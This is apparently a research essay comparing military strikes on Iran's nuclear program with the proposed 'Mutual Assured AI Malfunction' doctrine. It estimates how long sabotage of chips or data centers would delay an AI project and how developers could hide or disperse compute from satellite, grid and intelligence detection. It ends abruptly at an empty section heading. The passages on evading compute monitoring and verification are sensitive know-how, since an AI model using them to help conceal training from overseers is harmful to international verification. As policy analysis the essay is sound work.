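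Iran may have another such site. Albright's institute has identified a large tunnel complex near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, where visible work began in December 2025. By November 24, 2026, the complex had at least four active entrances. The institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. But Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thought it might be a missile base (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*).

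Iran was digging at Pickaxe Mountain before the attacks on its enrichment plants, so they did not start the project. They probably sped it up, since the work intensified after June 2025 and again in 2026. The construction shows that Iran expects more attacks. It doesn't show whether Iran has decided to build a bomb, because Iran would need a deep shelter either to build one there or only to protect the option of building one.

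### The argument that Iran now needs a bomb

Before June 2025 Iran was hedging, and many observers thought this gave it some protection because its enemies knew it could build a bomb quickly if pushed too far. They attacked anyway, and again eight months later, although Iran had not rushed to build a bomb in the meantime. An Iranian official could reasonably conclude that hedging had provoked the attacks rather than deterred them.

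Rosemary Kelanic of Defense Priorities, a think tank skeptical of American military intervention, said in July that Iran now had "a much greater incentive to weaponize" to deter attempts to overthrow its government. In *Iran's new leader is more open to pursuing a nuclear weapon* (2026), she called the war counterproductive to its stated goal. According to The Jerusalem Post, American officials also thought that Iranians who had long called a bomb the only real deterrent might now have more influence. These are predictions about a debate inside Iran's government that outsiders can't observe.

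People who make this argument often compare Iran with North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has not been attacked. Libya is the usual opposite example. It gave up its weapons program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all bombed before they had a weapon. A government that expects to make powerful enemies might conclude from these cases that it should get a bomb as quickly and secretly as it can.

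But North Korea also escaped attack before it had a bomb. In 1994 American officials held back partly because they feared a war in which North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul. Iran had counted on its missiles and regional allies to protect its program in the same way, but they didn't prevent either attack. North Korea's example may show why a government would want a bomb, but it is of little use to a government that can't protect itself while building one.

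A nuclear bomb would not deter every attack. Iran fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025, although Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Iran's first device would be crude and too large for a missile, so it would be a much weaker deterrent than North Korea's arsenal, and Iran's enemies might try to destroy it before Iran could build more.

A cautious government could therefore draw the opposite lesson, that coming close to a bomb without having one is dangerous. Iran was the only member of the treaty without nuclear weapons that had enriched uranium to 60 percent. A state with a small enrichment program, or none, would give its enemies less reason to attack.

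### Why hedging may still look safer

In *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, Michael Eisenstadt (2025) accepts that the attacks could help Iranians who want a bomb. But he thinks they could also help those who want to continue hedging, as long as Israeli intelligence has penetrated the program and Iran can't protect it from sabotage and bombing. If Israel is likely to discover an attempt to build a bomb, the attempt could provoke the attack the bomb was meant to prevent.

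A simple comparison, which comes from no study, shows how the two arguments fit together. Let a be the chance of another major attack if Iran keeps hedging. Let r be the chance that its enemies discover a dash for a bomb and attack before Iran finishes. Let k be how many times worse that attack would be than an attack on a hedging Iran. If a finished bomb would end the danger, which is a generous assumption, then a dash is safer than hedging when

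r × k < a

If k is 2 and Iran expects a 60 percent chance of another attack anyway (a), it should make a dash only if the risk of being caught (r) is below 30 percent. Kelanic's argument is mainly about a, which two attacks in eight months have surely raised. Eisenstadt's is mainly about r, which the same attacks also raised by showing how much Israel knew about Iran's scientists and leaders.

Physical damage also affects r, because a longer dash gives Iran's enemies more time to notice it. If they had a 10 percent chance of discovering the work in any month, they would catch a dash of four and a half months 38 percent of the time and one of ten and a half months 67 percent of the time. Those durations are the midpoints of the American estimates of how long Iran needed before and after June 2025. So the bombing may have discouraged a dash by making it slower, even though it also gave Iran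 another reason to want a bomb.

The war of 2026 may have weakened this deterrent by lowering k. The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader and bombed the country for weeks while it was only hedging, so they can't threaten much worse if it builds a bomb. Eisenstadt wrote before that war, and Iran was attacked even though it seems to have behaved for eight months roughly as he suggested it might.

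Iran's behavior since then is consistent with either argument. If Iran had decided to keep hedging, it would leave its enrichment plants in ruins, protect what it had left and avoid provoking another attack. It might do the same if it had decided to build a bomb but was waiting until Pickaxe Mountain was ready, because discovery would be less dangerous once it had a plant that bombs can't destroy.

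### Whether repeated strikes can hold the program down

Some supporters of the attacks expect that stopping Iran will take repeated strikes, one each time it starts to rebuild. If each attack destroys at least as much work as Iran has done since the last one, Iran never gets nearer to a bomb, however determined it becomes.

How often the attackers would have to strike again depends on how well they can monitor Iran's nuclear work. If Iran needs at least nine months to build a bomb, attackers who couldn't monitor the work at all would have to strike at least every nine months to be safe, and even then they might miss it. With good monitoring, they might wait years, until Iran began to build a bomb. The attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 were eight months apart, but nobody has shown that Iran was building a bomb when the second began.

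Israel and the United States knew enough about Iran's leaders to kill many of them, but they know much less about its nuclear equipment and material. On the day before the 2026 attack, the IAEA reported regular activity that it could not explain at bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). Satellite images have since shown every new road at Pickaxe Mountain, but not whether there are centrifuges inside. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the program, which suggests that its own sources are not enough. Each attack also gives Iran another reason to keep inspectors out, so repeated strikes weaken the inspections that the attackers would rely on to know when to strike.

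With much of Iran's air defense destroyed, attackers can fly over its nuclear sites more easily, but they may not be able to destroy the deepest ones. CSIS thinks even the bombs used on Fordow would have difficulty destroying Pickaxe Mountain. Bombing the entrances each time workers cleared them might stop a plant from operating, as long as the attackers kept watching. Troops could go inside, but in July Iran moved ground forces to protect a fortified nuclear site because it feared an Israeli commando raid, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026).

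Further strikes depend on political will. On July 21, 2026, President Trump said of Pickaxe Mountain, "We'll be hitting that area pretty soon, and very heavily." The United States apparently had not hit it by early September. On November 26 Trump said the United States would "definitely" hit the site if it attacked Iran again, but that it had not seen "any real activity" there lately. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for Republican losses in that month's congressional elections. Israel may be more willing to continue, but its aircraft can't carry the largest American bombs.

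Israel suffered almost no consequences from its 2007 raid on Syria. The 2026 war was in its seventh month by September, and Iran was still attacking American targets in the region in retaliation for strikes on its oil tankers. Najafi told the IAEA's board that the attacks had killed Iranian civilians, including children at a girls' primary school. If every round of strikes has consequences this severe, the United States is unlikely to strike every year.

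By December 2026 nobody had found a rebuilt enrichment plant, so repeated strikes had not failed. But Iran had spent much of the year making the next attack harder, and the United States had passed up the chance to hit Pickaxe Mountain while work there was still under way. Repeated strikes probably work best against a state that keeps rebuilding where its enemies can bomb, and Iran has largely stopped doing that with its enrichment plants.

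Strikes could also succeed by frightening Iran into an agreement. Eisenstadt thinks much depends on whether the attackers can turn military gains into a broader nuclear deal, or keep Iran from rebuilding by other means. In July 2026, however, American intelligence agencies judged that the strikes then under way were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the agencies expected an indefinite limbo between peace and war.

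Events over the following weeks supported that judgment. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Iran's leaders as largely united on outlasting the Americans, though a faction that favored negotiations was competing with ultra-hard-liners over what should follow the war. By November Iran was negotiating quietly but showed no sign of giving up its demand to keep enriching uranium. The assessment was about bargaining, however, and a government that refuses to make concessions may still be too frightened to build a weapon.

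### What would show that the attacks accelerated the program

To show that Iran had started rushing to build a bomb, investigators would need evidence that it was working on the weapon or the uranium for it, or that its leaders had decided to build one. The table lists the main signs and what was publicly known about each by early December 2026.

| Possible sign | What was publicly known |
|---|---|
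| Iran removes its 60 percent uranium from storage | Vehicle traffic near the Isfahan tunnels in February 2026, but no confirmed removal |
| Centrifuges run at a hidden plant | None found |
| Engineers resume work on the weapon | In July American agencies saw no restart, though Israel said it had bombed sites where such work was going on earlier in the year |
| The supreme leader orders a bomb | No known order |
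| Iran leaves the NPT | Bills drafted, no decision announced |

The Israeli claim is the closest thing to positive evidence. If it is accurate, Iranian scientists were developing parts for a weapon after the first attack. But American officials had suspected Iran of looking into a crude device before that attack, so the work may have continued an older effort.

Proof that Iran had rushed to build a bomb would not be enough to show that the attacks caused it, because Iran's leaders might have decided to build one anyway. Historians would also need records of what those leaders were planning before the attacks, or testimony from people who were in the room with them, as Jafar was with Saddam.

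The absence of such evidence after 18 months is somewhat reassuring, because American and Israeli intelligence were watching Iran far more closely than anyone watched Iraq in the 1980s. But Iraq hid its enrichment program for years even though inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and inspectors can't visit most of Iran's declared sites.

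## How much time sabotage would cost an AI project

In March 2025, three months before Israel bombed Iran, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

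AI has no equivalent of the Osirak strike to study, so an estimate of the delay has to start from how quickly a developer could replace the parts of its project. At recent rates of growth, destroying half of a developer's computing power would set it back roughly six to nine months, and probably less if it could buy or borrow replacements.

### Who would threaten whom

The three authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that the only state to have it could develop weapons fast enough to overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear deterrents. A state that built it and lost control would endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to stop the project first. The United States and China are the main examples, but any state able to attack such a project could threaten to do so.

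*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) especially favors deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. It replies to critics that, in most projections, this process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving rivals time to interfere.

The measures proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, for which the paper cites Stuxnet as a precedent, and then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants. Physical attacks come next, though the paper describes these as probably unnecessary. The most extreme steps are large attacks on many data centers and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

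MAIM would work best if nobody ever carried out the threat. A government that gives up a project because it expects sabotage loses time even though its chips are intact. But how seriously it takes the threat depends partly on how far an attack would set the project back. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues that a state loses about as much by halting a program as by having a rival wreck it. If an attack would cause a delay of only a few months, the state has even less reason to halt, because it would keep most of the program. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attackers could keep escalating, and that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, which would leave less for research.

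They also compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts", although under stricter definitions most such attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive. The comparison is not very encouraging, since the 2025 attack probably delayed an Iranian bomb by only about half a year.

### What a project could replace

A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips in data centers. The finished model is a file of numbers called weights. The table compares the parts of such a project with those of a nuclear program. The replacement times are rough judgments because few published measurements exist.

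| Part | Do copies exist? | Time to replace | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No, though factories keep making more | Months, or longer in a shortage or blockade | Centrifuges |
| Data centers | No, though the work may be able to move to others | Perhaps a year or more for a new one | A reactor or centrifuge hall |
| Power supply | Sometimes, as a backup source | As long as the repair takes | The power supply at Natanz |
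| Trained models | Yes, if the developer stores them elsewhere | Very little from a copy, months without one | Enriched uranium |
| Methods and code | Yes, in backups and researchers' memories | Little, unless the staff are lost too | Weapon designs |
| Staff | No, though rivals employ people with similar skills | Years for the most experienced | Weapons scientists |

Like enriched uranium, a trained model stores work the project has already done. A developer can protect that work better than Iran could protect its uranium, because it can copy the model's weights to another continent, and an attacker would have to find every copy.

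Unlike weapons-grade uranium, which no longer needs centrifuges once it has been enriched, a finished AI model still needs chips to run. Hendrycks and his coauthors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working around the clock to build more capable AI. If a developer kept the model's weights but lost nine-tenths of the chips running those copies, it could run only about 1,000.

MAIM's example ladder also lists the theft of a model as covert sabotage. Theft narrows the owner's lead by speeding up the thief, without slowing the owner.

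Chips are the hardest part to replace in large numbers, but the industry makes them far faster than Iran made centrifuges. By early 2026, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped another 2 million H100s' worth of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chain is still so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. That could delay a project longer than losing a data center would, but it would also hurt everyone else who buys from the same factories, possibly including the attacker.

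*Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building a data center underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which adds several years. It gives no replacement time for an ordinary data center, but those figures are consistent with a construction time of about a year or somewhat more.

An AI project's methods would be the hardest part to destroy, because several companies can already train similar models. The example escalation ladder includes deleting a developer's code and spying on its staff, but not killing them. If AI systems take over more of the research, a developer will depend less on its staff and more on its chips, so an attack on the chips would delay it longer.

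### The data centers that Iran struck

In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit commercial data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division. Fortune (2026) reported that drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and another damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage at some sites. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, so slowing an AI project was not the stated aim.

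AWS divides each region into groups of data centers called availability zones, and standard recovery plans rely on other zones in the region to take over if one fails. Those plans failed in the UAE because the strikes knocked out two of the three zones there at the same time, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

Repairs went slowly. Nearly two months later, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that in September AWS told customers it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain, where the damage had exceeded what its systems could withstand. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients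 to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon still offered no timeline for recovery six months after the strikes.

Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes AWS as saying that most of the data centers' customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. The time AWS needs to rebuild therefore greatly overstates the delay for those customers, just as reconstitution time can overstate the delay to a weapon.

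A leading AI developer would find it harder to move to other data centers than an ordinary customer, who needs a tiny part of Amazon's capacity. To train its largest model, the developer may need more chips than any cloud company has free. But the industry is always building more data centers. Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure. Iraq, by contrast, depended on France to replace the Osirak reactor.

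### A formula for lost compute

The following formula comes from no study. Suppose that a project's compute, the computing power it uses to train and run AI systems, grows by a factor g each year, and that an attack destroys a share x of it. If growth then resumes at the old rate, the setback in years is

ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln(g)

Sabotage that destroys some of a project's compute delays the project by the time it needs to get back to the compute it had before the attack, and it stays that far behind its original schedule afterward. If compute quadruples every year (g = 4), it doubles every six months, so losing half of it delays the project by six months. Losing 90 percent delays it by about 20 months.

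Recent measurements show slower growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing steadily, the total computing power in use will eventually grow at about the same rate. Epoch AI also estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, a period that includes a surge in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole, so g = 4 may still suit a leading developer.

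| Share of compute destroyed | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.4 months | 1.1 months | 0.9 months |
| 50 percent | 9 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 90 percent | 30 months | 23 months | 20 months |

An attack on one data center would probably delay a large developer by about as much as the first row shows. OpenAI, for example, rents its compute from several companies, principally Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. To delay a project by two years, attackers would have to destroy more than four-fifths of its compute, even at the slowest of the three growth rates.

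The formula probably overstates how long the delay would last, because it assumes that a project that loses 90 percent of its chips also buys 90 percent fewer new ones. If the factories are still running, the project might instead receive every chip it had planned to buy. With g at 2.5, it would start 30 months behind schedule, but would be only about six months behind after one year and about two months behind after two, because the lost chips would make up a shrinking share of the planned total.

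A project could shorten the delay further by using compute from elsewhere in its country. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. A project that used a tenth of its country's AI compute and lost all of it could replace it with a ninth of what remained, if the owners agreed or the government forced them to. But the leading developers could be using a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which could leave less to take over.

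A chip shortage would lengthen the delay, since a developer could replace its losses only by taking chips from other buyers. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize "how scarce the compute capacity" already is. If a blockade stopped all deliveries, the project couldn't start rebuilding with new chips until the blockade ended.

Better algorithms help a project recover because they get the same performance from less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that they have the same effect as tripling the project's compute each year. Combined with the growth in compute itself, this would raise the yearly improvement from 2.5-fold to 7.5-fold, and losing half the compute would set the project's capabilities back by about four months instead of nine. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so losing chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

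### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Amodei wanted time to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, and may extend the delay in January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

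The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled the effect of sabotage. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. Yet the formula gives a delay of four to six weeks if a project loses a tenth of its compute.

The difference arises because Anthropic kept its chips, staff, methods and earlier models, and its research continued. Chips that would have trained the new model can do other work until January. The formula, by contrast, describes a lasting loss of compute that affects everything the project does. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) makes a related point about a proposal that companies wait before using each new model for research. During the wait, researchers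 would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Another estimate from the AI Futures Project is much closer to the formula's. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) calculate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 percent of companies' compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company starts by devoting 64 percent of its compute to such research, so the limit would remove about three-quarters of it. In the formula, a lasting limit like this has the same effect as destroying that much compute once and letting growth resume, which gives a delay of 13 to 19 months, depending on g. The two estimates agree only roughly, and the 64 percent is an illustration, but the comparison suggests that the estimate for Anthropic's delay is low because the company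 gave up so little.

Sabotage that spoiled one training run while research continued might delay a developer by only days, whereas sabotage that destroyed most of its chips might delay it by a year or more. A surprise attack would probably set the developer back more than a voluntary delay of the same length, because the developer couldn't plan other work for its chips and staff. Covert interference could also go unnoticed for months and ruin everything the developer did in that time.

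These estimates also depend on when dangerous AI would arrive without interference. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to predict when AI will outperform top experts. Changing one assumption about how quickly AI's research judgment improves moves the predicted date from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month difference is longer than most of the delays in the table, so if a rival reached that level in 2028, an attacker couldn't tell from the date alone whether sabotage had delayed the rival.

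### How the delay compares with the lead

A delay of a few months could matter because the leading developers are close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) put China about six months behind.

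If an attack delayed the leading American company by six to nine months, Chinese developers might catch up with it. But another American company would take the lead, so the United States would lose only the few months by which that company had trailed. Iraq had a single nuclear program, whereas an attacker who wanted to set American AI back by nine months would have to hit all the leading companies at about the same time.

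Even then, China might gain less than the United States lost. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, and could steal American algorithms and models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American developers would therefore slow Chinese ones too.

The value of a delay of months depends on what the attacker wants. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If so, even a short interruption at the right moment might keep a rival from dominating. But they also want MAIM to hold off destabilizing development for "some years", and a single attack could do that only by destroying nearly all of the project's compute. If compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year (g = 2.5), a three-year setback requires destroying 94 percent of it.

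Attackers could strike repeatedly instead. They would have to destroy half of the project's compute every nine months just to keep the total from growing. The United States and Israel attacked Iran about that often in 2025 and 2026, but repeated strikes on the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power each time. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

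## Whether sabotage would make an AI project more secret and more determined

Most estimates of how long sabotage would delay an AI project assume that the developer rebuilds in the open and at its old pace. Critics of MAIM expect a response closer to Iraq's after 1981. They think a government that feared sabotage would move its AI work to hidden, hardened or dispersed sites, and might take control of the work and spend more on it.

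Sabotage would probably make some AI work more secret. But hiding a project as large as the leading ones would slow it a great deal, and those projects could increase their effort much less than Iraq could. A more serious problem for a saboteur is that it may know exactly where a data center is without knowing what it is used for.

### The case that threats breed secrecy

MAIM requires each side to see how close the other is to superintelligence. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China can do this. Chips and data centers are easy to count, but he thinks they measure progress unreliably because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it had spent far less than American developers spent on their leading models, and senior officials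 in Washington said they were surprised. Arnold also expects progress to come in jumps, possibly faster than spies can report it, and from many laboratories at once.

In his view, a country that feared sabotage would rationally respond with secrecy and deception. China might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it was. Closer spying would not solve the problem, because the same spies could steal the technology they were sent to monitor, so each side would treat them as potential thieves.

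Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever anyone proposes. This is partly right, but the threat of sabotage gives a developer reason to hide its buildings as well as its methods, whereas a race alone mainly gives it reason to protect its methods from theft.

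Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, attacks that everyone can see coming, and weapons that survive a first strike. They argue that MAIM lacks most of them, partly because developers might work underground or spread their computing over many places. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is meant to stop a project rather than avenge an attack, so it works without a surviving arsenal and even if nobody knows who the saboteur is. Their reply addresses some of the seven features, but a saboteur would still have to find a project that may be hidden or dispersed.

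Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that hiding and hardening AI sites would reveal a developer's intentions. If a state fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". This reply is weak, because people who want to avoid a conflict recommend the same precautions. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also favors making the AI industry more resilient. A fortified data center is therefore poor evidence of a bid for dominance, just as Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of a bomb.

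The fear of sabotage is already an argument for secure sites, even without an attack on a data center. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that the United States needs to start building secure facilities for a superintelligence project "yesterday" if it wants to keep China from stealing or crippling it.

### What gives a large project away

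A leading AI project is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. A site that size needs large transmission lines, which appear even in public satellite images, according to the proposed treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

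Smaller sites look more and more like ordinary buildings. The last three rows of the table come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| Size, in H100s | Power | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 megawatts | Transmission lines and a very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers that are unusual for so small a building |
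| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searched satellite images for data centers. It found every one in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. They conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. If somebody is, they think even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

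Sales records help estimate how many AI chips anyone could be hiding. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. However, knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had matched only about 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

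Electricity use can reveal much smaller operations. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall 2026) estimates that there were some 4,000 of these growing sites at the peak, each using about as much power as 16 H100s with their cooling. In the paper's example of a secret two-year training run, 20,000 H100s would use about 32 megawatts, and only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to mask that.

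But Parshall's method requires data from the power company. A government can get that from its own utilities, and treaty inspectors might get it from a country that cooperates. A hostile state would have to steal it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft, unlike satellites, need access to the target's airspace. Much of the research on finding hidden data centers assumes a treaty, so it overstates what a saboteur could find on its own.

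Construction is easier to see from abroad. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a leading model on the seabed. Cooling would be easy, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, interruptions came roughly every three hours, and technicians often have to fix faults by hand. Satellites would be most likely to spot the project while ships were laying its cables and lowering its capsules. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

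Observers can detect a tunnel without knowing its purpose, as at Pickaxe Mountain in Iran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish data centers from other facilities. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, speculates that China's huge new military command site may conceal an AI project. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there but adds that China would hide it if it existed, an argument that can justify suspicion of any large excavation.

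People may reveal a covert project that satellites miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and lie detectors among the ways to uncover one. Of these, only whistleblowers would be of much use to a hostile state, though it could also use its own spies. Arnold thinks China has the advantage here, because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. If so, the United States would be more likely than China to attack on bad information.

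### What hiding costs in speed

Suppose a developer with a million H100s moved all its work to a hidden site with 100,000, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out. It would lose nine-tenths of its compute. By the formula for lost compute, this would delay it by 20 to 30 months, the same as if an attacker had destroyed that share. A threat that drove such a developer into hiding could therefore delay it more than most attacks would.

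The developer could instead spread its work over many small sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculates that training a fairly large model this way, over ordinary internet connections, would cost about three times as much as training it in one place. For the largest models, efficiency falls further as the number of sites grows, and the hardware would cost billions of dollars, which a government could afford. Rahman also notes that the later stages of training are easier to disperse than pretraining. The work of running thousands of copies of a finished AI researcher, which MAIM is mainly meant to deter, might be easier to disperse too.

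A developer might not need to hide. In their essay, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. If they are right, a developer could protect itself by spreading its work across many visible sites, which would slow it down less than secrecy would. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, because leading projects currently depend on a few enormous data centers that can't easily be moved underground. Both views could be right at different times, since the present concentration makes sabotage easier, but a first attack would give developers a good reason to spread out.

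MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) offers a little evidence from war games in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed progress but never stopped it. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, admits the sample is small. The result also depends on what the organizers assumed about sabotage.

### Seeing the building without knowing its use

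Even a perfect map of data centers would not show who is using them or for what, which is the information MAIM most depends on. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that it can analyze a site perfectly and still not know who uses it, because developers rent computing power under deals that are sometimes secret. The same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions in the afternoon and to design a new AI model that night.

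Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead in AI, when it is preparing a national cloud service. An attack on those chips could start a war over a misunderstanding.

Secrecy makes an attacker more likely to mistake a harmless expansion for a bid for dominance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large Chinese expansion in twenty is a real bid for dominance. If American intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 80 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the harmless expansions, about 30 percent of their alarms are correct. If China then hides more, and the agencies raise the alarm for only 50 percent of the real bids and for 20 percent of the harmless expansions, only about 12 percent of their alarms are correct.

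Hendrycks and Khoja propose a more specific warning sign, the start of an intelligence recursion, which they expect rivals to notice in time. MIRI objects that a model good enough at programming to sell is also likely to be useful for AI research, so little separates ordinary business from the forbidden activity. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because the threat of attack is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but nobody can tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

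Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise red line. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to shut down the American power grid. But a state can easily avoid attacking a power grid, while an AI company can't stop improving its models' programming skills without giving up much of its business. A vague red line would therefore leave the company permanently at risk of sabotage.

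The RAND researchers feared that the two sides would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could lead to war. Each side fears that the other will attack because it believes its rival is close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with small acts of sabotage, which would give the target time to back down. That would make a sudden war less likely, but the target could also use the time to disperse its chips before the larger attacks.

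Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is to work if China threatens the United States. It gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave China nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these figures, which are Delaney's personal judgments, gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months.

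### How much harder a project could try

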